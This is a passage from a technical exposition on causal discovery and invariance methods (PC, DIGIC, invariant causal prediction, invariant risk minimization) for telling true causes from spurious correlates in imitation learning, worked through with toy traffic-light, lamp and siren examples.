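An imitator can do the equivalent by testing each feature against the action while holding all the other recorded features fixed. This reveals the pill's direct effect, because it compares people who are alike in whether they became pregnant. It also reveals the car positions, because with any two of them fixed, the third determines whether the driver acts. The moral graph used by DIGIC relies on this kind of comparison. A plain covariance matrix would still not reveal the car positions, because their correlations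 with the action are all zero, so the neural network would have to construct the odd-or-even rule as one of its extra variables.

Holding every other feature fixed requires a lot of data. With 20 yes-or-no features, the other 19 have 524,288 possible combinations, and most archives would have no more than a few rows for each. In practice, analysts have to assume something about the shape of the relation.

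The test also requires the feature to keep varying when the others are held fixed. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum et al., 2024) develops a method for finding the direct causes of a target variable and makes this requirement an explicit assumption. The assumption, called positivity, is that every combination of values of the candidate causes has a probability above zero. Case 1 satisfies it, but Case 2 does not because the lamp is never off at a red light.

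### An exact copy violates faithfulness

In Case 2 the wire makes the lamp (S) match the light (C) in every row, so once we know one, the other adds no information about A. A is therefore independent of S given C, and also independent of C given S. The graph S ← C → A entails the first independence but not the second, so the records are unfaithful to the graph.

Independence tests can't show which of the two results to trust. PC deletes the lines connecting the brake to the lamp and to the light, which leaves the brake connected to nothing. This error is at least detectable, because the graph implies that braking is unrelated to the light, and the two are clearly related in the records. A procedure that removes redundant features one at a time deletes only the one it tests first. If that is the light, the resulting graph looks sound but has the driver braking for the lamp.

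The matrix method also fails, because the correlation matrix has no inverse when one feature is an exact copy of another. Adding a small number to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, but the light and the lamp have identical columns, so they get identical entries in the inverse.

Marx and colleagues review several assumptions weaker than faithfulness. SGS-minimality requires that no arrow could be removed from the true graph without breaking the Markov condition. Frugality requires the true graph to have as few arrows as the Markov condition allows. Their own proposal, 2-adjacency faithfulness, handles XOR by also taking into account dependence between a variable and a pair of others. These assumptions recover some of the structures on which PC fails, but they do not help with an exact copy. The graphs S ← C → A and C → S → A both satisfy the Markov condition with two arrows, and removing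 any arrow from either graph would break it.

The measure-zero argument does not justify assuming faithfulness here. An error rate drawn at random from a continuous scale would almost surely not be exactly zero, but an engineer set this one to zero by running a wire.

Now suppose the wire has a loose connection, so that the lamp disagrees with the light in 0.1% of rows. The records are then faithful again. A rule that brakes for the light is wrong in 5% of rows. A rule that brakes for the lamp is wrong in

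0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.0509

of them, so using the lamp adds only 0.0009 to the error rate.

We can compare the three situations using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when they are independent:

| How often the lamp disagrees with the light | Light about brake | Lamp about brake | Light about brake, given the lamp | Lamp about brake, given the light |
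|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Case 1) | 0.714 | 0.416 | 0.298 | 0 |
| 0.1% (loose wire) | 0.714 | 0.710 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Never (Case 2) | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0 | 0 |

With the loose wire, a perfect test on unlimited data would still identify the light as the cause. But in 1,000 rows, there is a 37% chance that the lamp and the light match every time. In 10,000 rows we would expect about ten mismatches, and the driver would follow the light in nine or ten of them. That may be enough for a careful analyst, provided the record of the light is accurate. If instead the wire is sound but the log of the traffic light is wrong in 0.1% of rows, there would again be about ten mismatches, but the driver would follow the lamp in nearly all of them, and the same test would identify the lamp as the cause.

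### Determinism in MountainCar

De Haan and colleagues ran an independence test of this kind on MountainCar, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. The expert sees the car's position and velocity, which are the true causes of the expert's actions. The researchers added the previous action as a nuisance variable. It predicts the next action well because the expert tends to keep pushing the same way.

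They estimated how much each feature reveals about the action, first on its own and then given the past, meaning the previous state and the previous action:

| Feature | Bits about the action | Bits about the action, given the past |
|---|---|---|
| State variable 1 (cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| State variable 2 (cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

Each of the three features predicts the action on its own, and the nuisance variable predicts it better than one of the true causes does. Given the past, all three features' dependence on the action is close to zero, so PC would identify none of them as a cause. The nuisance variable's dependence is slightly the largest, but differences this small are probably estimation error.

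This happens because the simulator is deterministic. The past includes the previous position, velocity and action, which together fix the current position and velocity exactly. Once we hold the past fixed, the observation cannot vary, so it provides no further information about the action. The true causes are like the light in Case 2, because the past contains a complete copy of them.

De Haan and colleagues give further examples of features that the past determines. The frame of the car in a driver's view never changes. A robot with a fixed destination has the same goal in every observation of an episode, so this test would rule the goal out as a cause even though it strongly affects what the expert does. They conclude that determinism is so common in realistic tasks that passive causal discovery, the search for causes using only recorded data, cannot be applied to them.

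That seems to conflict with DIGIC, which found at least some spurious features from records alone and included a version of MountainCar among its tasks. But De Haan and colleagues hold the past fixed, while DIGIC holds the rest of the current observation fixed. In MountainCar, the velocity and the previous action do not determine the position, so the position can still vary and provide information about the expert's current action. Once the position and velocity are fixed, the previous action adds no information, because the expert chooses its action from those two. In principle, DIGIC's test would therefore reach the right answer on the same records where the other method failed.

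So the conclusion of de Haan and colleagues is too broad, but the exception holds only if the current observation does not contain enough of the past to determine the present. Many imitators take several recent frames as input to capture speed and direction. If the observation includes the previous position, velocity and action, the current position is again an exact function of the other features, and DIGIC has the same problem.

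DIGIC's own experiments may have run into this problem. If some of the multiplicative features were state variables multiplied by a constant, they differed from the originals only in scale within the single training environment, and no independence test could have told the two apart. That would fit the poor results in the table of removed features.

### When the common cause is missing

In Case 3, where the records leave out the siren, these methods fail for another reason. The full graph is S ← U → A. Lamp and brake are independent given the siren. This is the only independence among the three variables, and the graph entails it, so faithfulness holds.

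PC starts with a line between lamp and brake. It keeps the line after the first test because the lamp predicts braking, and it runs no second test because the records contain no other variable to hold fixed. Since the lamp comes on before the driver brakes, the algorithm's user would point the line from lamp to brake and conclude that the driver brakes because of the lamp. DIGIC would also keep the lamp, because it is the action's only neighbour. With either method, more data would make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

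Causal sufficiency, the assumption that no two recorded variables share a hidden common cause, fails here. A weaker assumption is enough for finding the causes of an action. Garrido Mejia and colleagues allow hidden common causes among the candidate features and rule out only those that link a feature to the target. In Case 1, for example, a hidden timer that controls both the traffic light and the lamp would do no harm, because the light would still account for all the dependence between the lamp and the brake. The siren is harmful because it affects the driver directly.

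A hidden common cause can also conceal a real effect. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (Brulé, 2017) describes a model in which a hidden coin toss Z sets X to the same value as Z, and Y is 1 only when X and Z differ. Y is therefore 0 in every record, as if nothing affected it. But if somebody set X by hand, Y would be 1 half the time. This model violates both faithfulness and causal sufficiency.

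Some algorithms, such as FCI, allow for hidden causes. FCI has a special mark for a connection that could be an arrow, a hidden common cause or both. Given the lamp records and the order of events, it would put that mark between lamp and brake. This is the correct response to the data, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer should cover the lamp.

Other methods replace causal sufficiency with a different assumption. Shao and colleagues use the history of a trajectory as an instrument, a variable that influences the recorded state but has no connection to the action except through that state. Case 3 offers no such variable, because each row records only the lamp and the brake at a single moment.

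## Invariance across environments: what it shows and what passes it

Independence tests look for causes within a single table of records. Another family of methods compares tables from different environments and assumes that the expert follows the same rule in each. For example, a driver who moves to a new town is assumed to respond to red lights the same way as before, though the share of lights that are red may change.

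In a structural causal model, the driver's action has an assignment A := f(C, noise). Changing how often the light is red changes the assignment for C but not f, so P(A | C) stays the same. More generally, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) state in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that the distribution of a target given all its direct causes does not change when somebody intervenes on variables other than the target.

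The principle has two conditions that real archives can easily violate. First, the target must depend on its causes in the same way in every environment. If drivers brake at 95% of red lights in one town and 85% in another, P(A | C) differs between the towns even though the light causes the braking in both. Second, the set must include every direct cause, accurately recorded. If a log misreads the traffic light one time in ten, the recorded light behaves exactly like the noisy lamp in Case 1, and its relation to braking changes with the share of red lights.

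### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turn the principle into a search procedure called invariant causal prediction:

1. List every subset of the recorded features, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether the distribution of the action given those features is the same in every environment. Discard the subset if the test rejects this at significance level α, say 5%.
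3. Return the features that appear in all the remaining subsets.

With probability at least 1 − α, every feature in the output is a true cause. The complete set of true causes is one of the subsets, and because it is invariant, the test discards it with probability at most α. If it remains, no feature outside it can appear in all the remaining subsets. This argument does not assume faithfulness or require knowing which variables changed between the environments.

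The table below applies the procedure to Case 1 in two towns, one where the light is red half the time and one where it is red a fifth of the time. Each entry is the probability of braking.

| Features held fixed | 50% red | 20% red | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.23 | fails |
| Lamp (on / off) | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0.67 / 0.07 | fails |
| Light (red / not red) | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 | passes |
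| Light and lamp | 0.95 / 0.05, whatever the lamp | 0.95 / 0.05, whatever the lamp | passes |

The two subsets that pass have only the light in common, so the output is the light.

With little data, the test keeps subsets it should discard. The method then intersects more subsets, so it returns fewer features rather than wrong ones. The method also needs a lot of computation, since 20 features already have more than a million subsets. For linear models, Peters and colleagues propose a fast version that fits one regression per subset to all the data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

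Gene-knockout experiments illustrate the idea. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the experiments than in the ordinary observations, so the empty set of causes failed the invariance test. Among measurements with similar activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the two kinds of data did not differ significantly. The second gene therefore passes as a possible cause, but the method would return it only if every subset without it failed.

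### The output in the three cases

The result for Case 1 depends on what differs between the towns. If the light is red half the time in both and only the rainfall differs, the lamp's figure is 0.86 in both. The driver also brakes in half the rows in each town, so even the empty set passes, and the method returns nothing.

If the lamp itself differs between the towns, the comparison can show that the lamp is unreliable but can't confirm that the light is a cause. If the sensor in the second town errs 30% of the time, P(A=1 | S=1) drops to 0.68 there, so the lamp alone fails the invariance test. But the overall rate of braking is still one half, so the empty set passes and the output is again empty.

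| Records | What differs between towns | Subsets that pass | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, noisy copy | Share of red lights | {light}, {light, lamp} | light |
| Case 1, noisy copy | Lamp's error rate | empty, {light}, {light, lamp} | nothing |
| Case 1, noisy copy | Rainfall only | all four | nothing |
| Case 2, exact copy | Share of red lights | {light}, {lamp}, {light, lamp} | nothing |
| Case 3, hidden siren | Share of moments with a siren | none | no subset passes |
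| Case 3, hidden siren | Rainfall only | empty, {lamp} | nothing |

In Case 2, P(A=1 | S=1) is 0.95 whether the light is red half the time, a fifth of the time or almost never. The lamp passes every comparison that the light passes. The empty set fails, and every subset that passes contains the light or the lamp. So at least one of the two must be a cause, but the method can't determine which.

In Case 3, if sirens are equally common everywhere, the lamp passes, but so does the empty set. If sirens are rarer in one town, both subsets fail, so the analyst can infer that something is missing from the records or that the drivers' rule has changed.

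The method can also give a false answer in Case 3. Suppose one fleet stores every moment on the fire station road, while another saves memory by storing every moment when the lamp is on and only a quarter of the rest. The driver brakes in 50% of the first fleet's rows and about 72% of the second's, so the empty set fails. In both fleets, the driver brakes in 86% of rows with the lamp on and 14% with it off, so the lamp passes and the method wrongly returns it as a cause.

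The theorem still holds. Peters and colleagues deliberately state its invariance assumption without the word "causality", and they show separately that the true causes satisfy it when the environments arise from interventions on variables other than the target. Keeping some rows and dropping others isn't such an intervention. If somebody in the second town had operated the lamp by hand, drivers would still have braked half the time, the empty set would have passed, and the method would have correctly returned nothing.

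### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction requires a list of meaningful features, but a camera image supplies pixels, and no single pixel causes braking. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization for such data. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the observation into features, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from them. The method picks the pair with the lowest total error among those in which the same w is the best possible classifier in every environment.

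For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that the average label given Φ(X) = h is the same in all environments, for every value h that occurs in all of them. Searching for such pairs directly is difficult, so the practical version fixes w at the number 1 and minimizes

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where R_e is the error in environment e and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment.

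Because the constraint applies only to averages, a true cause can satisfy it in some cases where invariant causal prediction fails. In the three-line model from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the noise in Y has a different variance in each environment, so comparing the full distribution of the errors would discard X_1, although it is the true cause. But the average of Y given X_1 is the same in both environments, so X_1 satisfies the weaker constraint.

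The two methods also handle ambiguity differently. Invariant risk minimization always returns a predictor, and its objective favors accurate ones. This helps in Case 1 when the lamp's error rate varies, because the light is then the most accurate invariant predictor. Invariant risk minimization can find it, while invariant causal prediction returns nothing. In Case 3 with equally common sirens, favoring accuracy leads to selecting the lamp. In Case 2 the light and the lamp both have 5% error, so the objective favors neither.

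Arjovsky and colleagues also examine two simpler alternatives. The first is to minimize the error in the worst environment. This is equivalent to minimizing a weighted average of the errors, so it keeps any spurious feature that helps in all the training environments. The second is to learn a representation that has the same distribution in every environment. They object that this can enforce the wrong kind of invariance, since a true cause may be more common in some environments than in others.

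### Invariant causal imitation learning

In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2021), Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar apply these ideas to an imitator that learns only from recorded demonstrations. They assume that each observation combines a state s, which contains the causes of the expert's action, with noise variables that differ between environments. They also assume that no hidden variable affects the action.

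The method trains one network to extract s in all environments and a separate network per environment to extract the noise. It also trains a classifier to predict the environment from s, and adjusts s until the classifier can't. Other loss terms keep s and the noise independent and ensure that together they predict the next observation. The policy then learns to predict the expert's action from s. A final term discourages actions that would lead to observations unlike the expert's.

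Bica and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks. In three, the spurious features were copies of some state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. At test time the multiplier was a random number between −1 and 1. Over ten runs per setting, the method consistently earned more reward than the alternatives. In the fourth task, a video game, the training environments tilted the picture ten degrees to the left or right, and the test environment did not tilt it.

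A second environment can expose a spurious feature that is just the original variable times a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1, the feature is an exact copy of the variable, and doubling it in the second environment breaks the match. But if the expert responds only to the variable's sign, the doubled copy still predicts the expert's actions, so it passes in both environments. A policy that relies on the copy would then reverse its actions if the multiplier were negative at test time.

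They also used intensive-care records to imitate clinicians' decisions about whether to put a patient on a ventilator. They added a feature that matched the clinician's action with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. Their method agreed with the clinicians in 85.5% of test cases, against 78.3% for behavioural cloning and 79.4% for the best other baseline. Adding the invariant risk minimization penalty to four existing methods changed their accuracy by between −2.8 and +0.8 percentage points.

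This is good evidence that the method can remove a correlate whose correlation with the action varies across environments. It provides no evidence about global correlates, which hold in every environment, because the researchers built the variation into the training data. Bica and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs at least two training environments with different interventions on the spurious features.

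Bica and colleagues also assume that s has the same distribution in every environment, a requirement that Arjovsky and colleagues criticise. In the example of the towns with 50% and 20% red lights, the traffic light helps the classifier tell which town a row comes from, so training pushes the representation away from the light. Invariant causal prediction can identify the light because the share of red lights differs between the towns, but Bica and colleagues have to assume that there is no such difference.

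### Stable features that are not direct causes

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes stable features, those whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, as "often direct causes of the label". This definition leaves room for exceptions. Applying it to the driving examples gives at least six kinds of feature that can be stable without being a direct cause of the action:

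| Kind of feature | Example | A change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a cause | Lamp wired to the traffic signal | A broken wire |
| Noisy sign of a recorded cause | Lamp switched by a light sensor | A different share of red lights, or a different error rate |
| Noisy sign of a hidden cause | Lamp outside the fire station | A different share of sirens, or a different error rate |
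| Effect of the action | Brake light on the dashboard | Drivers who brake more or less often |
| Indirect cause | Timer that controls the traffic light | A timer with a different programme |
| Unrelated feature | Colour of the road signs | A different overall rate of braking |

Unlike the others, the timer is not spurious, because changing it by hand would change when drivers brake. But a policy that relied on the timer instead of the light would fail at a junction where the lights follow a different programme. Peters and colleagues likewise warn that a set of indirect causes need not be invariant.

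The unrelated feature does little harm to a policy because it predicts nothing. Its passing the test matters for the search procedure, because the empty set passes under the same circumstances, and the procedure then returns the empty set.

### DIGIC's example against invariance

Chen and colleagues argue that methods based on differences between environments can misidentify causes. Their own method, DIGIC, looks for direct causes through conditional independence. Their example has an action A and three features. X_3 is the true cause of A, while X_1 depends on X_3 but has no effect on A. X_2 is constant within each of two environments but differs between them. The joint distribution of A, X_1 and X_3 is the same in both.

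In a driving example, X_3 could be the traffic light, X_1 the noisy lamp from Case 1, and X_2 the name of the town on the navigation screen. Chen and colleagues conclude that the variation shows that X_2 is spurious but makes X_1 look like a cause.

The conclusion about X_1 holds for a method that keeps every invariant feature. Such a method keeps the lamp because P(A | X_1) is the same in both environments. Invariant causal prediction doesn't keep it, because the overall distribution of A is also the same in both environments. The empty set therefore passes, and the method returns no features, which is uninformative but not false.

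Invariant risk minimization is harder to judge. Given X_3, the feature X_1 adds no information about the action, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the most accurate predictor uses X_3 alone. Plain behavioural cloning would learn the same predictor. When data are scarce or X_3 is harder to read from the image, a model may rely on X_1, and the invariance penalty does not prevent this because nothing relevant varies across environments. This fits the result of DIGIC's experiment with a spurious feature that did not vary.

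The conclusion about X_2 is doubtful. Testing whether P(A | X_2) is invariant requires rows with the same value of X_2 in both environments, and there are none. The condition that Arjovsky and colleagues give covers only values that occur in all environments, so X_2 passes by default. Comparing the two values does not help either, because P(A) is the same at both. A test of the action's conditional distribution would therefore not reject X_2.

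Only the distribution of X_2 differs between environments. The environment classifier of Bica and colleagues would detect this, since X_2 identifies the environment perfectly. But a method that rejects features for this reason would also tend to reject the traffic light when the share of red lights varies between environments. Removing X_2 also achieves little here, because X_2 does not predict the action.

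The example does show that independence tests can help where invariance fails, because they expose X_1 within either town, just as they exposed the lamp in Case 1.

### How different the environments have to be

Invariant causal prediction returns a particular cause only if every subset of features that omits it fails in some comparison between environments. Peters and colleagues show that adding environments never shrinks the set of causes the method can identify, and that pooling environments never enlarges it. In a linear Gaussian model, the method can identify every cause from ordinary observations plus, for each feature, one environment in which someone set only that feature to a value other than its average. Archives rarely contain so many experiments, and Peters and colleagues expect that the environments available in practice will often identify only some of the causes.

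An analyst can sometimes get several environments from a single archive. Peters and colleagues allow splitting it by any variable that is not downstream of the target. If lights are red more often at rush hour, splitting the Case 1 records by time of day creates the difference in base rates that exposes the lamp. Splitting them by whether the car slowed down would be a mistake, because it sorts them by the action itself. No split helps in Case 2, because the lamp matches the light in every row.

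The size of the difference also matters. With 50% and 20% red lights, about a hundred lamp-on rows from each town would usually reveal the drop from 0.86 to 0.67. If the shares were 50% and 45%, the drop would be from 0.86 to 0.84, and detecting it as reliably would take more than 8,000 such rows from each town. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a similar relationship in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. They use a number γ to measure how differently the environments disturb the spurious features, and in one class of models the necessary sample size is proportional to 1/γ². When γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. They conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

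The problem is harder when there are several spurious features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) points out that every representation satisfies the invariance constraint if there is only one environment. It also proves that with more than one environment, a predictor that relies on non-invariant features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower error than the best truly invariant predictor.

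A small model shows how. Let A be +1 for braking and −1 otherwise, and let two features follow the action:

Z_1 := m_1·A + noise
Z_2 := m_2·A + noise

where the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The multipliers (m_1, m_2) are (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second. Each feature on its own has a different relation to the action in the two environments. But their sum is 3A plus noise of variance 2 in both, so Z_1 + Z_2 is perfectly invariant. Its sign matches the action in about 98% of rows, which is better than the traffic light's 95%. In a third environment with multipliers (−1, −1), it matches in only 8%.

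A combination of k such features has k adjustable weights, and keeping it constant across E environments imposes E − 1 equations. With k or fewer environments, some combination always satisfies these equations, and it usually predicts the action. Ruling out every such combination of 20 spurious features therefore requires at least 21 environments. The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues prove for their method requires a number of environments proportional to the number of parameters in the representation, although two were often enough in their experiments.

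Zhou and colleagues express the requirement as a condition on a matrix. For every pair of environments, take the difference between their average spurious features, multiply this vector by its own transpose, and add up the results. In the label-driven model above, the multipliers play the role of the averages. The first two environments differ by (1, −1), which gives the matrix

[ 1 −1 ; −1 1 ]

with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero belongs to the direction (1, 1), which is the sum that passed. Adding the third environment changes the eigenvalues to 25 and 3, so no direction remains undisturbed. The smallest eigenvalue therefore indicates whether the environments expose every combination. A measure taken feature by feature, such as γ, can miss the problem, because both Z_1 and Z_2 vary between the first two environments.

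Zhou and colleagues suggest a practical diagnostic based on how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, but it is a rough guide at best. In Case 2, changing the share of red lights from 50% to 20% lowers the lamp's correlation with braking from 0.90 to 0.86. The diagnostic detects some diversity, yet each state of the lamp still predicts braking exactly as well, and the light's correlation falls by the same amount.

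A method can fail even with suitable environments if its test for invariance is too weak. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies "two-bit environments", which have a binary label and two binary features, and shows that two such environments are enough to determine which predictors are invariant. A version of invariant risk minimization that restricts the final classifier to a single scaling factor still fails there. The paper attributes the failure to the method's definition of invariance, not to a shortage of environments.

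The weakness is easy to reproduce with the penalty in the formula above. Let Y, X_1 and X_2 take the values +1 and −1. X_1 matches Y 90% of the time everywhere, while the rate for X_2 varies. Under squared error, the predictor

0.625·X_1 + 0.331·X_2

has a penalty of essentially zero in every such environment, however X_2 behaves. If X_2 matches Y 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, this predictor has an average error of 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the best predictor based on X_1 alone. The method therefore prefers it. In an environment where X_2 matches only 10% of the time, the error rises to 0.76. The sign of the prediction still follows X_1, so a policy that used only the sign would escape harm, but one that used the size of the prediction would not.

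The penalty misses this because it checks only whether rescaling all the predictions together would lower the loss in each environment. A full check would compare the average of Y across environments at each value of the predictor. When X_1 is +1 and X_2 is −1, that average is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0 in the second.

Finding the invariant feature can also require too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search finds the feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can find it if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that ordinary driving records are this difficult.

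### What robustness to every intervention would require

An imitator that coped with broken wires, faulty sensors and changes in traffic could not rely on the lamp. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider local interventions, which set a variable to a constant or transform its value without regard to other variables, and random mixtures of these. They prove that if an agent chooses optimally under all such mixtures, then for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the outcome. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its choices determine an approximate causal model.

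The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a traffic light it can't see is red. Somebody forces the light to red with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. If the light is normally red a fifth of the time, the probability of red is q + 0.2·(1 − q), which passes one half at q = 0.375. Someone who sees the agent switch its guess at 0.375 can calculate that the light is normally red a fifth of the time. More elaborate mixtures can be used to work out how the variables depend on one another.

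The theorem has two limits that matter for imitation learning. It covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment that determines its success. A driver's decisions do affect that environment, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks. The theorem also requires far broader robustness than good performance in several towns, including robustness to interventions on every variable in the environment.

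The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. If a learning algorithm guaranteed good decisions under all these interventions, we could recover the causal structure from its training data by training an agent and studying its choices. In Case 2, the records do not show whether the driver responds to the light or the lamp, so no algorithm trained on them alone could guarantee such decisions.

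## Why no test on the records can separate some structures

Independence tests and invariance tests both compare the expert's actions across rows in which some feature happens to differ. Nobody sets the feature. Any test that works this way is an observational perturbation test, a descriptive name, not a standard one. Such tests take several forms:

- **Matched comparison.** Find rows that agree on every other feature but differ in the lamp, and compare what the driver did.
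- **Slice.** Keep only part of the records, such as the rows recorded at night, and check whether the lamp still predicts braking there.
- **Shuffled column.** Reassign the lamp's recorded values to rows at random, and measure how much worse a fitted rule then predicts the action.
- **Comparison of environments.** Check whether the lamp predicts braking equally well in every town, as invariant causal prediction does.

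### No rows to compare

To find out whether the driver responds to the lamp, we need rows in which the lamp differs while the traffic light stays the same. Case 2 has none because the lamp is an exact copy of the light. Statisticians call this a failure of positivity, or overlap, and it occurs in every slice of the records and in every town with the same wiring.

We can't learn what the driver would do at a red light with the lamp off by shuffling the lamp column. If we shuffle it in the 2,000 rows of Case 2, about 500 rows will have a red light with the lamp off, but the action in each of those rows is still what the driver did with the lamp on.

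Suppose an analyst has fitted the rule "brake when the light is red". Its error rate stays at 5% when the lamp column is shuffled, while the error rate of the rule "brake when the lamp is on" rises from 5% to 50%. Shuffling therefore shows which column a fitted rule uses, but not which one the driver uses.

### The general argument

Missing rows can't be the whole explanation, because no rows are missing in Case 3, the one with the hidden siren. The lamp is on in half the rows, and the records contain no other feature to hold fixed. A more general argument covers both cases:

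1. Two causal models imply the same distribution of records in every environment from which the archive was drawn.
2. A test is a function of the records. It takes the rows as input and returns a verdict, such as "the driver responds to the lamp".
3. If the input has the same distribution under both models, then so does the verdict.
4. The test therefore returns "the driver responds to the lamp" equally often whichever model is true.

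Suppose the driver ignores the lamp in one model and responds to it in the other. The probability that a test reports "responds" is its false-alarm rate in the first model and its power in the second. These are equal because both models produce the same distribution of records. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore detects a real response only 5% of the time, which is no better than chance, and raising its power to 90% would also raise its false-alarm rate to 90%.

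The same thing happens to a Bayesian, who updates by the rule

posterior odds = prior odds × P(records | model 1) / P(records | model 2)

The two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1. Someone who starts out thinking it 20 times more likely that the driver ignores the lamp than that the driver responds to it will still think so after a million rows.

### The siren and its rival

In the siren model of Case 3, the siren (U) affects both the lamp (S) and the brake (A), and the lamp has no effect on the brake. The rival lamp model has no siren. The lamp comes on at random half the time, and the driver brakes in response to it with probability 0.86 when it is on and 0.14 when it is off.

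| | Siren model | Lamp model |
|---|---|---|
| P(S=1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(A=1 \| S=1) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| P(A=1 \| S=0) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| P(A=1 \| do(S=1)) | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| P(A=1 \| do(S=0)) | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The first three rows of the table determine the whole distribution of the records, so no test on the records can separate the models. But the models predict different results when somebody switches the lamp by hand.

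Assuming faithfulness doesn't separate the siren model from the lamp model, because both are faithful to their graphs. The lamp model is faithful because its graph implies no independence and its records contain none. Assuming causal sufficiency separates them, but it rules out the siren model, which is the true one in Case 3.

There are many more candidates, since a driver could respond partly to the siren and partly to the lamp. We can use the records to calculate bounds on the lamp's effect that hold for all of them. In the 1,000 rows where the lamp was already on, forcing it on changes nothing, so the driver still brakes in 860. In the other 1,000 rows, the driver might brake in any number from none to all. So P(A=1 | do(S=1)) is between 0.43 and 0.93. By the same reasoning, P(A=1 | do(S=0)) is between 0.07 and 0.57. The lamp's effect is the difference between the two, which could be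 anywhere from −0.14 to +0.86, so we can't tell from the records whether the lamp makes braking more or less likely.

*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of how this can harm an imitator's performance. Drones film cars on a highway, recording the traffic around each car (Z) and whether the driver accelerates (X). In one example, the driver accelerates at random and scores 0.5 on average. In the other, the driver obeys a horn that the drone can't record, and scores a perfect 1. The horn and the wind together determine Z, but Z alone carries no information about the horn.

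In both examples, the four combinations of X and Z each make up a quarter of the records. The best policy for the random driver's road accelerates exactly when Z is 0, and it scores 1 there. Every policy based on Z alone, including this one, scores 0.5 on the other road. Nothing in the records indicates which road the drone filmed.

### The wire and its rival

For Case 2, the light model has the driver braking for the traffic light (C), while the lamp model has the driver braking for the lamp. In both, the wire sets S := C. In either model, the probability of a row is

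P(C = c) × P(A = a | C = c)

if the lamp matches the light, and zero if it doesn't. The models therefore agree on the records however often the light is red.

If somebody forces the lamp on while the light is not red, the driver brakes with probability 0.05 in the light model and 0.95 in the lamp model. The difference reverses when somebody forces the lamp off at a red light, where braking is more likely in the light model.

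Some experiments would also fail to separate these two models. If a traffic engineer turns the signal red by hand and leaves the wire connected, the lamp comes on too, and both models predict braking with probability 0.95.

The exact copy makes the records unfaithful to both graphs, so an analyst who required faithfulness would have to reject both the true graph and the alternative.

Brulé gives an even simpler pair of models. One is the hidden coin-toss model, in which Y is 0 in every record. In the other, Y stays 0 even if somebody sets X by hand.

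### When the siren rate varies

The argument's weak point is usually its first premise, that the two models agree in every environment. It fails if sirens are more common in some towns than in others. With the same 90% agreement between lamp and siren, the siren model implies these figures:

| Share of moments with a siren | Lamp on | P(A=1 \| S=1) | P(A=1 \| S=0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 0.67 | 0.07 |
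| 50% | 50% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.93 | 0.33 |

A lamp model with a single rule for all drivers cannot match this table. It predicts 0.86 and 0.14 in every town. In the town with the fewest sirens, it predicts braking in 33% of rows, but drivers brake in 23%, so a test can easily reject the model.

The records cannot rule out the lamp model if drivers in different towns may respond to the lamp differently. In the causal graph, this difference is an arrow from the environment to the brake. With that arrow, the model can match any number of towns, because the lamp's frequency and the drivers' response can be set separately to match each town's records. To rule it out, we have to assume that drivers follow the same rule everywhere. Methods based on invariance make this assumption, which may well be reasonable for drivers who sat the same test, but it does not come from the records.

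Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, replace that assumption with a weaker one. They let the environment affect every variable, including the outcome, but require the mechanisms to vary independently of one another. Knowing how often the lamp is on in a town then provides no information about how drivers there respond to it.

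The table above violates this requirement if the lamp model is true. In towns where the lamp is on more often, drivers brake more readily whether it is on or off. The siren model explains this pattern, because more sirens make the lamp come on more often and drivers brake more readily.

The paper's test for the pattern pairs rows from the same town and checks whether the lamp in one row helps predict the braking in the other, once the other row's lamp is known. Under the paper's assumptions, which include faithfulness, the first row's lamp helps only if a hidden common cause exists. In simulations, and in tests that combined artificial outcomes with real data on twins, the test usually gave the right answer, especially when the hidden cause had a large effect.

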